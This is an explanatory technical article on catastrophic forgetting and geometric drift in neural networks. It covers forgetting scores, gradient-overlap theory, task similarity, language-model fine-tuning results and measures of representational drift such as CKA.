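# Catastrophic forgetting and geometric drift in networks trained on changing data

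## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a neural network's performance on earlier data, caused by training on later data. For example, a network that reads handwritten zeros and ones almost perfectly may soon label every zero "two" or "three" if it then trains only on twos and threes. Psychologists who used networks as models of human memory drew attention to the effect in 1989, and it still affects any system that must keep learning after its initial training. Geometric drift is a related effect in which the network's internal representations of old inputs shift as training continues, whether or not its accuracy on them falls.

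### Weights, features and probes

A predictive network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a prediction, such as a probability for each of ten digits. The adjustable numbers are the weights, written together as w. Training also needs a loss, L(w), a single number that grows as the predictions on a batch of examples get further from the right answers. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(w), lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. One gradient step moves all the weights a short way downhill:

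w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Training repeats the step thousands of times on new batches. The loss covers only the examples in the current batch, so nothing in the formula keeps the network's answers on other examples from changing.

Most networks consist of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. A layer's activations for an input are called the input's representation, or its features. The final layer, called the head, turns features into a prediction, usually by computing a weighted sum of them for each class. The layers before it form the backbone. Accuracy on old data may fall because the backbone no longer produces features that distinguish the old classes. It may also fall when the features still distinguish those classes but the head maps them to the wrong ones.

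A linear probe separates the two cases. The experimenter freezes the backbone, discards the head, and trains a new linear head on the frozen features with labelled examples from the old data. If the network itself gets 30% of the old examples right and the probe gets 85%, the features still hold most of the information the old problem requires. The probe needs the old labels, so it can diagnose forgetting but not fix it, and it detects only information that a weighted sum of the features can recover. Because even an untrained backbone can support a fair probe score on easy images, the natural comparison is the probe score from before the later training.

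### Ways in which data can change

Forgetting becomes a problem under distribution shift, a change in the data that a model receives. The inputs may change while the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a car's vision model is trained on images of road signs in summer and then used in snow. The labels may change in frequency while each class looks the same, as when influenza goes from rare to common among a clinic's coughing patients in January. Or the relation between input and label may change, as when a flat's rent rises after a railway station opens nearby, even though its floor area and street are the same.

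One network could in principle be right about both the old and the new road-sign data. But a network given only a flat's description cannot predict both the old rent and the new one, so a good learner should lose some accuracy on the old rents. A score that counts lost accuracy does not distinguish between these cases.

A task is a stretch of the data stream over which the distribution stays the same. Naive sequential training means training on one task after another without doing anything to reduce forgetting. Joint training means training on the data from all tasks mixed together, and it is the usual upper reference for performance.

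### The arithmetic experiment

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the problem in 1989, using a network that learned sums. Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989) describes a network with 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units. The input layer had 12 units for each of the two digits and four for the operation. Three neighbouring units represented each number, so 3 and 4 shared two units. When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set of additions, the network learned them all.

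They then taught the network sums in the order a child might meet them. It trained first on the ones facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no errors, then only on the twos facts. A single pass through the twos cut the share of correct answers on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second pass cut it to 30%. French (1999) reports in the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the share fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. In experiments where people learned one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one, they forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained their network on a version of that task, it again forgot abruptly.

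Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network with the same settings and removed the sums that the two sets shared. Averaged over five runs, the network answered all 16 ones facts correctly before training on the twos, 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five. This confirmed the effect, but they doubted its importance because the training came in rigid blocks that no child would experience. They also questioned whether the network had really lost the ones facts. They tested this using savings, a measure from the nineteenth-century memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus of how much time a learner saves when relearning old material. After 40 passes through the twos, their network answered 12.5% of the ones correctly. Retraining on a mixture of ones and entirely new threes raised this to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. Much of that speed could not be credited to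 memory, since the network did about as well on the threes over those five passes. Over the first 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, so some trace of the ones had survived.

In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Roger Ratcliff (1990) tested networks on recognition memory, the ability to tell previously seen items from new ones. He used the field's standard procedures and presented the items one after another. The networks rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones either declined or rose and fell irregularly, whereas in people it improves. Ratcliff tried networks of various types and sizes, as French notes, and the forgetting occurred in more than one of them.

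French treats these results as an extreme form of the stability-plasticity dilemma, the problem any model of memory faces in keeping old knowledge (stability) while acquiring new knowledge (plasticity). A lookup table is perfectly stable because adding an entry does not change the others, but it cannot handle inputs it does not contain. A network stores all its knowledge in one shared set of weights, which lets it handle unseen inputs but also means that changing the weights can disturb all of that knowledge.

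### Three ways to set the test

How much a network appears to forget depends heavily on what the test requires of it. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) showed this in *Three scenarios for continual learning* using split MNIST. MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and the split version presents them as five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. A network trained on this sequence can be tested in three different ways.

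In task-incremental learning, the network is given each image's task at test time and only has to choose between that task's two digits. In domain-incremental learning, it isn't given the task, but all tasks share the same two labels, so it only has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all the classes seen so far, so it has to work out the task as well as the digit.

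| Setting | Question at test time | Naive sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which digit of this known pair? | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | First or second of an unknown pair? | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 19.9% | 97.9% |

The figures are van de Ven and Tolias's average accuracies over all five tasks at the end of training, each a mean of 20 runs of a network with two middle layers of 400 units. In the middle column, class-incremental accuracy is almost exactly 20%, the score of a network that gets the last pair entirely right and every earlier digit wrong. If accuracy on the last pair is near perfect, the domain-incremental figure implies about 49% on the other four pairs, which is roughly chance. When the network is told which pair a digit belongs to, the same calculation gives about 84% on the earlier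 tasks, a modest loss. Joint training does well in all three settings, so the network is large enough to learn all ten digits, and the forgetting comes from the order of the data. A claim that a method "prevents forgetting on split MNIST" therefore means little unless it specifies the setting, since methods that protect important weights do far better when the pair is known than in the class-incremental setting.

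All three settings assume clear boundaries between tasks during training. Van de Ven and Tolias note that the scheme does not apply when one distribution changes gradually into the next, and that the problem may then be much harder.

### The accuracy matrix and the forgetting score

To follow forgetting over a whole stream, researchers test the network on every task so far each time it finishes a new one. Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on task j after training on task k. These numbers form the accuracy matrix. An invented stream of three tasks might give this one, in per cent:

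| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | | |
| Task 2 | 40 | 93 | |
| Task 3 | 30 | 55 | 94 |

The bottom row gives the final average accuracy: (30 + 55 + 94) / 3 = 59.7%. The standard forgetting score for a task is its accuracy just after the network learned it, minus its accuracy later. With T tasks in all,

F(j) = a(j, j) − a(T, j)

Accuracy has fallen by 95 − 30 = 65 points on task 1 and 93 − 55 = 38 points on task 2, so mean forgetting is 51.5 points. The mean excludes the last task because no training has followed it. Some papers measure the drop from the best earlier accuracy instead of the accuracy just after learning the task, but the two are the same in this example.

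The score is easy to compute and interpret, but it can make a network that learned little look good. A network that reached only 35% on task 1 and ended at 30% has forgotten 5 points, far fewer than the network in the table, though it ends up knowing no more. Papers therefore also report final accuracy, and some express the loss relative to what the network had learned. The severity of a drop also depends on how accurate guessing would be. A fall from 95% to 50% leaves a network no better than chance on a two-way choice, but still far above chance on a hundred-way choice.

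F can also miss other losses. Later training sometimes improves performance on an earlier task, which is called backward transfer, and if a network gains ten points this way and loses ten through forgetting, F is zero. Accuracy also depends only on the network's top answer, so it doesn't change when confidence in the right digit falls from 99% to 51%, or when the features move a long way but the head still happens to classify them correctly.

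### Forgetting as a loss of self-consistency

In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose a definition of forgetting that does not depend on tasks or accuracy. They start with a learner that trains on data drawn from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new to the learner, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they shift on average, the learner has lost information.

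To measure this, one copies the learner at time t and lets the copy generate its own labels, at random, with the probabilities it assigns to them. For a classifier, which has no model of what images look like, the inputs come from an outside source such as a validation set. The copy then trains on k of these self-made examples by its ordinary rule. Averaging the predictions of many such copies gives a distribution q*, to compare with the original predictive distribution q. The propensity to forget is the gap between them:

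Γₖ(t) = D(q ‖ q*)

where D is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Suppose an exact Bayesian learner is predicting the tosses of a coin. It keeps a probability for every possible bias of the coin and updates them all after each toss. If it starts with all biases equally likely and sees three heads, it gives the next toss a 4/5 chance of heads. If it then learns from a toss it imagines, it has a 4/5 chance of imagining heads and moving to 5/6, and a 1/5 chance of imagining tails and moving to 4/6. The average is still 4/5, so the imagined toss doesn't change its prediction on average. A network with a single weight, the log-odds of heads, can behave differently. If it also starts at 4/5 and takes one gradient step on an imagined toss with a learning rate of 2, heads take it to about 0.86 and tails to about 0.45. Its average prediction drifts from 0.80 to about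 0.77 without any outside evidence.

Sanati and colleagues prove that, in general, exact Bayesian updating has zero propensity to forget, even when the learner's model of the world is wrong. The learner's parameters still change with every observation, so a change in parameters is not in itself forgetting. The definition also allows for justified revisions. A rent model that revises its figures after the station opens loses accuracy on the old rents, and the standard score penalizes this loss, but the revision need not involve any self-inconsistency.

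Networks trained by gradient descent violate the condition. In a small network that learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points, with the classes arriving in sequence, the propensity to forget jumped at the boundary between tasks. It was also above zero in networks whose data never shifted. More surprisingly, when Sanati and colleagues varied the network's size and an optimiser setting on a regression problem, the networks that trained fastest showed a moderate amount of forgetting rather than the least.

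A low Γ is therefore not enough to recommend a learner, since one that ignores all new data gets the best possible score, zero. The absolute values also depend on the problem, so a digit classifier's Γ can't be compared with an image generator's. Because the self-generated examples come from the learner's current predictions, Γ measures how prone its way of updating is to forgetting at a given moment. Counting how many zeros and ones the network misreads after training on twos and threes still requires the old test set and the accuracy matrix.

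## Why does learning from new data change old predictions?

All of a network's predictions depend on the same weights, so a step that corrects the prediction for one input usually changes the predictions for others too. For a small step, we can calculate the size of those changes with a few lines of algebra.

### The change after one step

Write f(x) for the network's prediction for an input x, and suppose for now that it is a single number. Training has moved on to a new example with input x′ and target y′, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x′) − y′)². By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss is the error, e = f(x′) − y′, times ∇f(x′), the gradient of the prediction itself. One gradient step therefore changes the weights by

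Δw = −η e ∇f(x′)

The prediction for an old input x changes by roughly ∇f(x) · Δw, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the products. Substituting Δw gives

Δf(x) ≈ −η × [∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)] × e

A training step on a new example changes the prediction for an old input by minus the learning rate, times the overlap of the two inputs' gradients, times the error on the new example. The sign is negative because the step reduces that error.

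Halving the learning rate η halves the change from one step, but the network then takes about twice as many steps to fit the new example, so the total change stays about the same. The change also depends on the network's error on the new example. It is zero if the network already predicts the example correctly and large if the prediction is badly wrong.

The overlap is large when raising the same weights would raise both predictions. It is zero when the two predictions depend on different weights, or when the contributions of shared weights cancel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the empirical neural tangent kernel as the table of overlaps for every pair of training examples, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats it as a measure of similarity specific to the model. Two photographs that look alike to a person can have a small overlap in one network and a large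 one in another. For classifiers, *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives a version with one more factor. This factor shrinks as the network grows confident about the old input, so the same shift in the network's raw scores changes its probabilities less.

Because the new loss contains no term for f(x), later steps have no reason to undo any drift in the old prediction.

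Whether the drift does harm depends on the old target. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) applies the same expansion to the old loss. A small step on new data lowers the old loss if the gradients of the old and new losses are less than 90 degrees apart, and raises it if they are more than 90 degrees apart. The gradients conflicted in streams that presented digits pair by pair or airline data one group of airlines at a time, but mostly did not in streams ordered by time. This rule does not apply when the network fits the old data perfectly, because the gradient of the old loss is then zero. Any movement of the old prediction still raises the old loss, but in proportion to the square of the movement, so the loss rises slowly at first and then faster.

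Gradient conflict also predicts which questions a language model forgets. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) took the questions whose gradients conflicted with those of the new training data and split them into thirds by the strength of the conflict. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights forgot 137 questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 4 in the third with the weakest. On medical questions, the counts were 113 and 37.

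### An example with two weights

The smallest model that forgets has two weights and no hidden layer. Its prediction is w · x, so ∇f(x) is x, the overlap of two inputs is their dot product, and the formula for the change in a prediction is exact.

Let the old input be a = (1, 0) with target 1, and the new input b = (0.6, 0.8) with target 0. Both have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6, the cosine of the 53-degree angle between them. Training on a from zero weights gives w = (1, 0), which predicts 1 for a and 0.6 for b.

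Now training switches to b, where the error is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step subtracts 0.1 × 0.6 × b from the weights, leaving them at (0.964, −0.048). The prediction for b drops from 0.6 to 0.54, and the prediction for a drops from 1 to 0.964. At every step, the prediction for a falls 0.6 times as far as the prediction for b. By the time the prediction for b reaches 0, the weights are (0.64, −0.48) and the prediction for a has fallen to 0.64.

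This loss was avoidable, since the weights (1, −0.75) predict exactly 1 for a and 0 for b. Reaching them from (1, 0) requires changing only the second weight, but every step on b moves both weights along the direction of b. Gradient descent stops at the point nearest to (1, 0) that fits b, and the new data provides no way to distinguish that point from the one that also fits a.

The digit classifier that forgot its first eight digits in split MNIST did not lack capacity, since it learned all ten when it saw them mixed. Larger networks also forget. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers whose number of weights varied by a factor of about ten. The wider networks did better on each task, but they lost nearly the same percentage of their first-task accuracy after training on the second task.

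### Partly similar inputs do the most damage

Suppose that (1, −0.75) remains the right answer for all data, and b rotates to an angle θ from a. The target for b then changes with the angle, since it is always what the weights (1, −0.75) would predict. After training on a, the error on b is 0.75 sin θ. The overlap is cos θ. Fitting b therefore moves the old prediction by

0.75 × sin θ × cos θ

| Angle between a and b | Overlap | Error on b before fitting it | Old error after fitting b | Old error if b's target stays at 0 |
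|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

When inputs a and b are identical, the model already predicts b correctly, so training on b changes nothing. When they are at right angles, the error on b is large, but correcting it doesn't affect the prediction for a. The damage to the prediction for a peaks at 45 degrees, where the error on b and the overlap between the inputs are both sizeable.

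The last column differs because it holds b's target at 0 while b rotates. The error on b before training is then cos θ, and the error on a after training is cos² θ, which keeps growing as the inputs become more alike. At 15 degrees the model forgets a almost completely. Weights that fit both examples still exist, but they are far away, at about (1, −3.7). Whether similar tasks cause more forgetting therefore depends on what else is held fixed.

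Ramasesh and colleagues carried this reasoning over to deep networks with a frozen-feature model. They trained a network normally on the first task, then fixed its backbone and let only the head learn the second, an approximation they based on their finding that the layers nearest the output change most. The prediction is then a weighted sum of fixed features, so features take the place of inputs in the calculation. The change in an old prediction obeys the bound

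|Δf(x)| ≤ η × ‖Θ(x)‖ × ‖∂L/∂f‖

Here Θ(x) lists the overlaps between the features of x and those of each new training example, ∂L/∂f lists the new errors, and the double bars denote length. If all the overlaps are zero, the old prediction can't change. But large overlaps don't necessarily cause forgetting. If the second task repeats the data of the first, the overlaps are as large as they can be, yet the head just trains further on the same data and forgets nothing.

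The model helped explain two results that looked contradictory. Ramasesh and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. A network that had first learned to tell two kinds of vehicle apart forgot less after training on two more kinds of vehicle than after training on two kinds of animal. But when a network first learned two kinds of animal and two kinds of vehicle, training on new vehicles hurt its performance on the old vehicles more than on the old animals. Their explanation is that the first network had never needed to tell animals from vehicles, so its features for the two overlapped. This made the animal task fairly similar to the original task, but slightly less similar than the new vehicle task, and so it did more damage. The second network had learned to separate animals from vehicles, so training on new vehicles interfered less with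 what it had learned about animals.

To test this, they added a third class, "other", to the first task and filled it with images from classes in neither task. This pushes the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it reduced forgetting. They then varied the similarity directly by blending each old training image and its label with a new image and label in the same proportion. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. This fits the hump in the two-weight example. But blending changes the labels as well as the images, so the result does not show how much of the hump comes from feature overlap alone.

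### Similar inputs and similar rules

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, also found a hump, but along a different axis. In a teacher-student experiment, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network whose weights are fixed. Lee and colleagues trained the student on two teachers in turn, one for each task, and gave it a separate head for each. Both tasks used inputs from the same random distribution. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two teachers' first-layer weights, which ran from 0 for unrelated teachers to 1 for teachers that responded to the same feature.

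They derived equations that predict the student's error at every stage of training for large inputs, and simulations matched them closely. The student forgot most when the teachers were moderately similar. When the teachers were unrelated, it kept its old performance for a while and then lost a little. When they had identical first layers, its error on the old task rose quickly but levelled off at a low value. They suggest that a student can devote one hidden unit to each of two unrelated teachers, and that correlated teachers are harder to separate.

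In the two-weight example, the inputs change but the rule linking them to targets stays the same. Lee and colleagues kept the inputs the same and changed the rule. Ramasesh and colleagues considered similarity between features, which depend on both the inputs and what the network learned earlier. The three curves have the same shape but describe different relationships.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, varied both kinds of similarity in one linear model. Hidden variables generate the inputs and the targets, and the two tasks can share the first mapping to a degree ρₐ and the second to a degree ρ_b, each between 0 and 1. When the inputs have many more dimensions than the hidden variables, the average performance that the model retains on the first task is

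R = 1 − ρₐ² (ρₐ² − 2ρₐρ_b + 1)

A value of 1 means perfect retention, and 0 means the model does no better than before any training. If the inputs are unrelated (ρₐ = 0), R is 1 whatever the outputs. If the input features are identical (ρₐ = 1), the formula reduces to 2ρ_b − 1, so the model does worse than an untrained one when the correlation between the output mappings (ρ_b) is below 0.5. As in the last column of the table, familiar inputs with new answers are the harmful case. In a version of MNIST with hidden variables, shuffling the pixels between tasks left retention high, while changing the outputs pushed it below chance, as the formula predicts. Lee and colleagues found a less lopsided pattern, perhaps because their student's separate heads kept the second task from overwriting the first task's readout.

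Whether forgetting peaks at intermediate task similarity also depends on how many weights the model has relative to the data. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyses a pair of linear tasks in which the second is a copy of the first with a fraction α of its input dimensions randomly rotated. With far more weights than the data require, the worst-case expected forgetting is α²(1 − α)² on a normalized scale, which peaks when half the dimensions are rotated. Hiratani's formula gives the same hump-shaped curve when the output mappings are identical. With barely enough weights to fit the data, forgetting is 2α, so it rises steadily as the tasks become less alike. Neural networks trained on MNIST images with shuffled pixels showed the same two patterns.

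There is little evidence outside supervised learning. In a master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained an agent to find short routes through graphs and found that task similarity alone had no statistically significant effect. The agent stored a separate number for each combination of state and action, so it had no features that could partly overlap.

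### Long sequences and repeated tasks

The two-weight example stops after the second task. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyzes forgetting over a long sequence of tasks, each with any number of examples. The analysis assumes that the model has more weights than any one task needs, that at least one set of weights fits every task, and that the model trains on each task until it fits that task exactly.

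The weights that fit a given task form a flat set, such as the line of all w with w · b = 0 in the example. Gradient descent projects the weights onto that set, meaning it moves them to the nearest point on it. If w* fits every task, it lies on all of these sets, and projecting onto a set that contains w* can never take the weights further from w*. In the example, the distance to (1, −0.75) falls from 1.25 at the start to 0.75 after training on a, and to 0.45 after training on b. Training on b therefore brings the weights closer to a perfect solution even though it makes the prediction for a worse. The procedure is the same as the Kaczmarz method, which solves a large system of equations by satisfying one block at a time and is one of a wider family of methods called alternating projections.

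For two tasks, Evron and colleagues prove that the model is guaranteed not to forget, however the inputs are labelled, only if every angle between the two sets of inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues, 2021) studies a linear model in which each task's inputs are nonzero only on some axes, so the angles between tasks are always 0 or 90 degrees. Evron and colleagues note that their own results therefore imply no forgetting in this model when one rule generates the targets of both tasks.

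Over longer sequences, forgetting can be far worse, even when each task differs only slightly from the one before. Forgetting, measured as the average squared error over all tasks seen so far, can come arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1 if each task appears only once. In the sequence that achieves this, the early tasks stay close to the first, and later tasks turn in small steps until the last is almost at right angles to the early ones. Because neighbouring tasks are so alike, each projection brings the weights only slightly closer to w*.

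Revisiting tasks limits forgetting. If T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, then after k rounds of fitting (and more than T full cycles) forgetting is at most T²/√k, whatever the tasks are. If each task is instead chosen at random, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of independent input directions in a task. With only two tasks, the worst-case forgetting drops from 0.125 after one pass through both to about 0.009 after ten. The angle between tasks that causes the most forgetting shrinks from 45 degrees to about 13 over the ten passes, because nearly parallel tasks do little damage at first but take a long time to reconcile. For such tasks, convergence to w* can be arbitrarily slow even though forgetting is bounded.

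*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) later showed that forgetting can shrink even without repeating tasks. If T tasks appear once each in random order, expected forgetting shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/4), up to a constant that depends on the scale of the data and the solution, regardless of the number of weights. The damaging sequence therefore causes forgetting because of the order of its tasks. Fitting a whole task is equivalent to taking one gradient step on a modified loss, so training on a shuffled sequence of tasks behaves much like ordinary training on shuffled data.

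All of these guarantees hold only if some w* fits every task. No w* fits the flat rents from both before and after the railway station opened unless the inputs include the date or the station.

### New facts in a language model

If the overlap account is right, new facts should damage old ones in proportion to how similarly the model represents their subjects. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. They first trained the model on 8,000 facts that it already knew and 8,000 that it didn't. Its accuracy on other familiar facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy did not fall this way when they trained the model only on facts it knew.

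Overlap was one of several possible causes. The model might also have run out of capacity for facts, or learned to give an answer even without the relevant fact. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases. With a million facts about places with name-like labels, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, the loss stayed between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Either limited capacity or a tendency to answer regardless should have lowered accuracy in both cases.

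They also built names between these extremes by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of the new names and of real cities. Then they trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
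| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified memory that stores an answer for each subject under a key, which is the subject's representation. One training step on a new fact changes the score of any answer for an old subject by the product of the learning rate, a term that depends on the answers, and the overlap between the new and old subjects' keys. This is the one-step formula from the start of this section, with keys in place of gradients. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between their keys.

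The account correctly predicts the order of the rows in the table, but not the size of the differences between them. Similarity rises by a factor of 1.6 from the top row to the bottom, while the loss rises by a factor of about five. Some departure from proportion is expected, because the model loses a fact only when a wrong answer's score exceeds the right one's, so small disturbances cause no loss and larger ones can cause a lot. Names that are more similar to real cities also share more word pieces with them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

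The results of the attempted remedies also suggest interference. On the original mixture of facts, a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. With 10,000 name-like places, a penalty on the distance between the weights and their earlier values left a loss of about 10 points, close to the loss with no penalty. Strengthening this penalty reduced the loss only by impairing the new learning.

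### What fixed-feature theory leaves out

In the memory model, the keys stay fixed while the answers change, but in the real language model the keys moved. Kaplan and colleagues tracked the representations of familiar places at a middle layer and measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the old and current versions. Drift reached about 5% in the first pass through the data, whether the places had random identifiers or name-like ones. It then stayed there for the random identifiers but rose to about 11% for the name-like ones.

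Most exact results on forgetting assume that the overlaps between gradients on different examples, known as the kernel, stay fixed during training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that closed-form theories mostly cover linear models, and kernel models trained with squared loss, and proposes extending them to text generation. In very wide networks trained with small learning rates, the kernel hardly changes, so results for linear models carry over. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that training with a fixed kernel cannot be the heart of deep learning, because nothing that happens inside the network during training can then affect the outcome.

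Adding one layer to the two-weight example breaks the fixed theory. The network now computes a single feature, h = u · x, and predicts v × h, starting from u = (1, 1) and v = 1. For two inputs at right angles, a = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), it predicts 1, which is correct for a. We then train it on c with a target of 0. A linear model would forget nothing, since a · c = 0. But here both predictions depend on v, and the overlap of their gradients is 1. With small steps, v and the second entry of u shrink together towards zero, and so does the prediction for a. Freezing the overlaps at their starting values gives a final prediction of 0.5 for a. The linear and frozen-overlap answers are both wrong because the overlap depends on weights that training changes. As before, a perfect solution was available, with u = (1, 0) and v = 1.

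In this small network the feature of a stays at 1 throughout, and a new head would restore the old prediction at once. Likewise, any model with frozen features has zero geometric drift, so a linear probe scores exactly as well after the second task as before it. But features in real networks do move. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) trained models on pairs of tasks while controlling how much the tasks' features overlapped. In some cases the second task enlarged the features it shared with the first, and the old head made errors because it had been fitted to smaller values. When the overlap and the agreement in how the tasks used their features were both set to 0.5, accuracy fell by 0.26 at the network's own output and by 0.12 with a probe, which would have lost no accuracy if the features had been frozen.

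## Which layers change when the data shift?

As a network trains on new data, its features for old inputs change much more in some layers than in others. In most image classifiers, the layers nearest the output change the most. How large the change appears and whether it harms performance both depend on the measure used.

### Three measures of drift

To measure drift, researchers record a layer's features for a set of old inputs at one point in training and again later. The simplest measure is displacement, the distance ‖z_new − z_old‖ between an input's old and new features. However, displacement also grows when all the feature vectors get longer without changing direction. The angle between the old and new features avoids this problem. *Stable-Drift* (2025), which follows a model from one hospital's data to another's, uses one minus the cosine of this angle, averaged over several layers.

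Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of features. Let each row of a matrix X hold the old features of one input, let the same row of Y hold its new features, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed this score for comparing networks. It has a more intuitive equivalent. The dot products between all pairs of inputs form one table for the old features and another for the new, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each read as a long list of numbers. *POUR* (2025) proves that CKA stays at exactly 1 if all the features rotate together or grow by the same factor.

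Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, introduced representation discrepancy, the worst misfit that remains after the best linear map from the new features to the old:

D = min over T of [ max over x of ‖z_old(x) − T z_new(x)‖ ]

The matrix T can rotate, stretch or shear the features. If D is zero, the old outputs of any linear head can be recovered from the new features by applying T and then the old head.

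### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a network separates two classes whose features are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The head outputs the first coordinate, 1 or −1. Later training rotates the features by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (0, −1), but leaves the head unchanged, so it now outputs zero for both classes. Yet YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY each have a single nonzero entry, 2, so CKA is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1. A linear probe that uses the second coordinate separates the classes perfectly, and the discrepancy is zero because T can rotate the features back.

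Other shifts in the data change other combinations of layers. Each of the last two rows of this table uses four inputs, one for each choice of signs, and a head that reads the second coordinate.

| Change in the features | Displacement | CKA | Discrepancy | Old head | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±1, 0) rotates by 90° | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | Fails | Perfect |
| (±1, 0) grows to (±3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | Perfect | Perfect |
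| (±1, ±1) stretches to (±10, ±1) | 9 | 0.71 | 0 | Perfect | Perfect |
| (±10, ±1) flattens to (±10, 0) | 1 | Above 0.999 | 1 | Fails | Chance |

The stretched features have the largest displacement and the lowest CKA, but the network has lost nothing. The flattened features have the smallest displacement and a CKA of almost 1, but no linear head can separate the classes any more. Their CKA stays high because it depends mainly on the directions in which the features vary most, and the class depended on a direction with little variation. A single outlier can also distort the score. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how moving one example's features can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical sets almost to zero while the classes remain separable.

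Real networks can show something like the rotation. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), networks that replayed old data largely kept the pairwise geometry of their first-task examples even as the individual features drifted.

### The layers nearest the output

Ramasesh and colleagues combined CKA with two tests that don't rely on it. In their first benchmark, a network learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, with a separate head for each set. The second benchmark changed the inputs but kept the labels. It used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes of photographs form 20 broader groups. The network had to name the group, and the classes within it changed between tasks. For example, the aquatic mammals might change from dolphins to whales. They used three architectures: VGG, a plain stack of layers, and ResNet and DenseNet, which also have connections that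 skip layers.

On both benchmarks and in all three architectures, features near the input hardly changed during the second task, while CKA fell substantially near the output. When Ramasesh and colleagues froze the first few layers before training on the second task, accuracy on that task changed little, so the network could learn the new classes without changing those layers.

For the reset test, they trained a network on both CIFAR-10 tasks in turn, then restored some layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers below the head raised first-task accuracy substantially, while resetting the same number of the lowest layers helped much less. This is stronger evidence than the CKA scores because it directly measures how the changed weights affect accuracy. In a further test, they kept the lower layers as they were after the second task and retrained only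 the last few layers on the first task, which brought first-task accuracy almost back to its original level.

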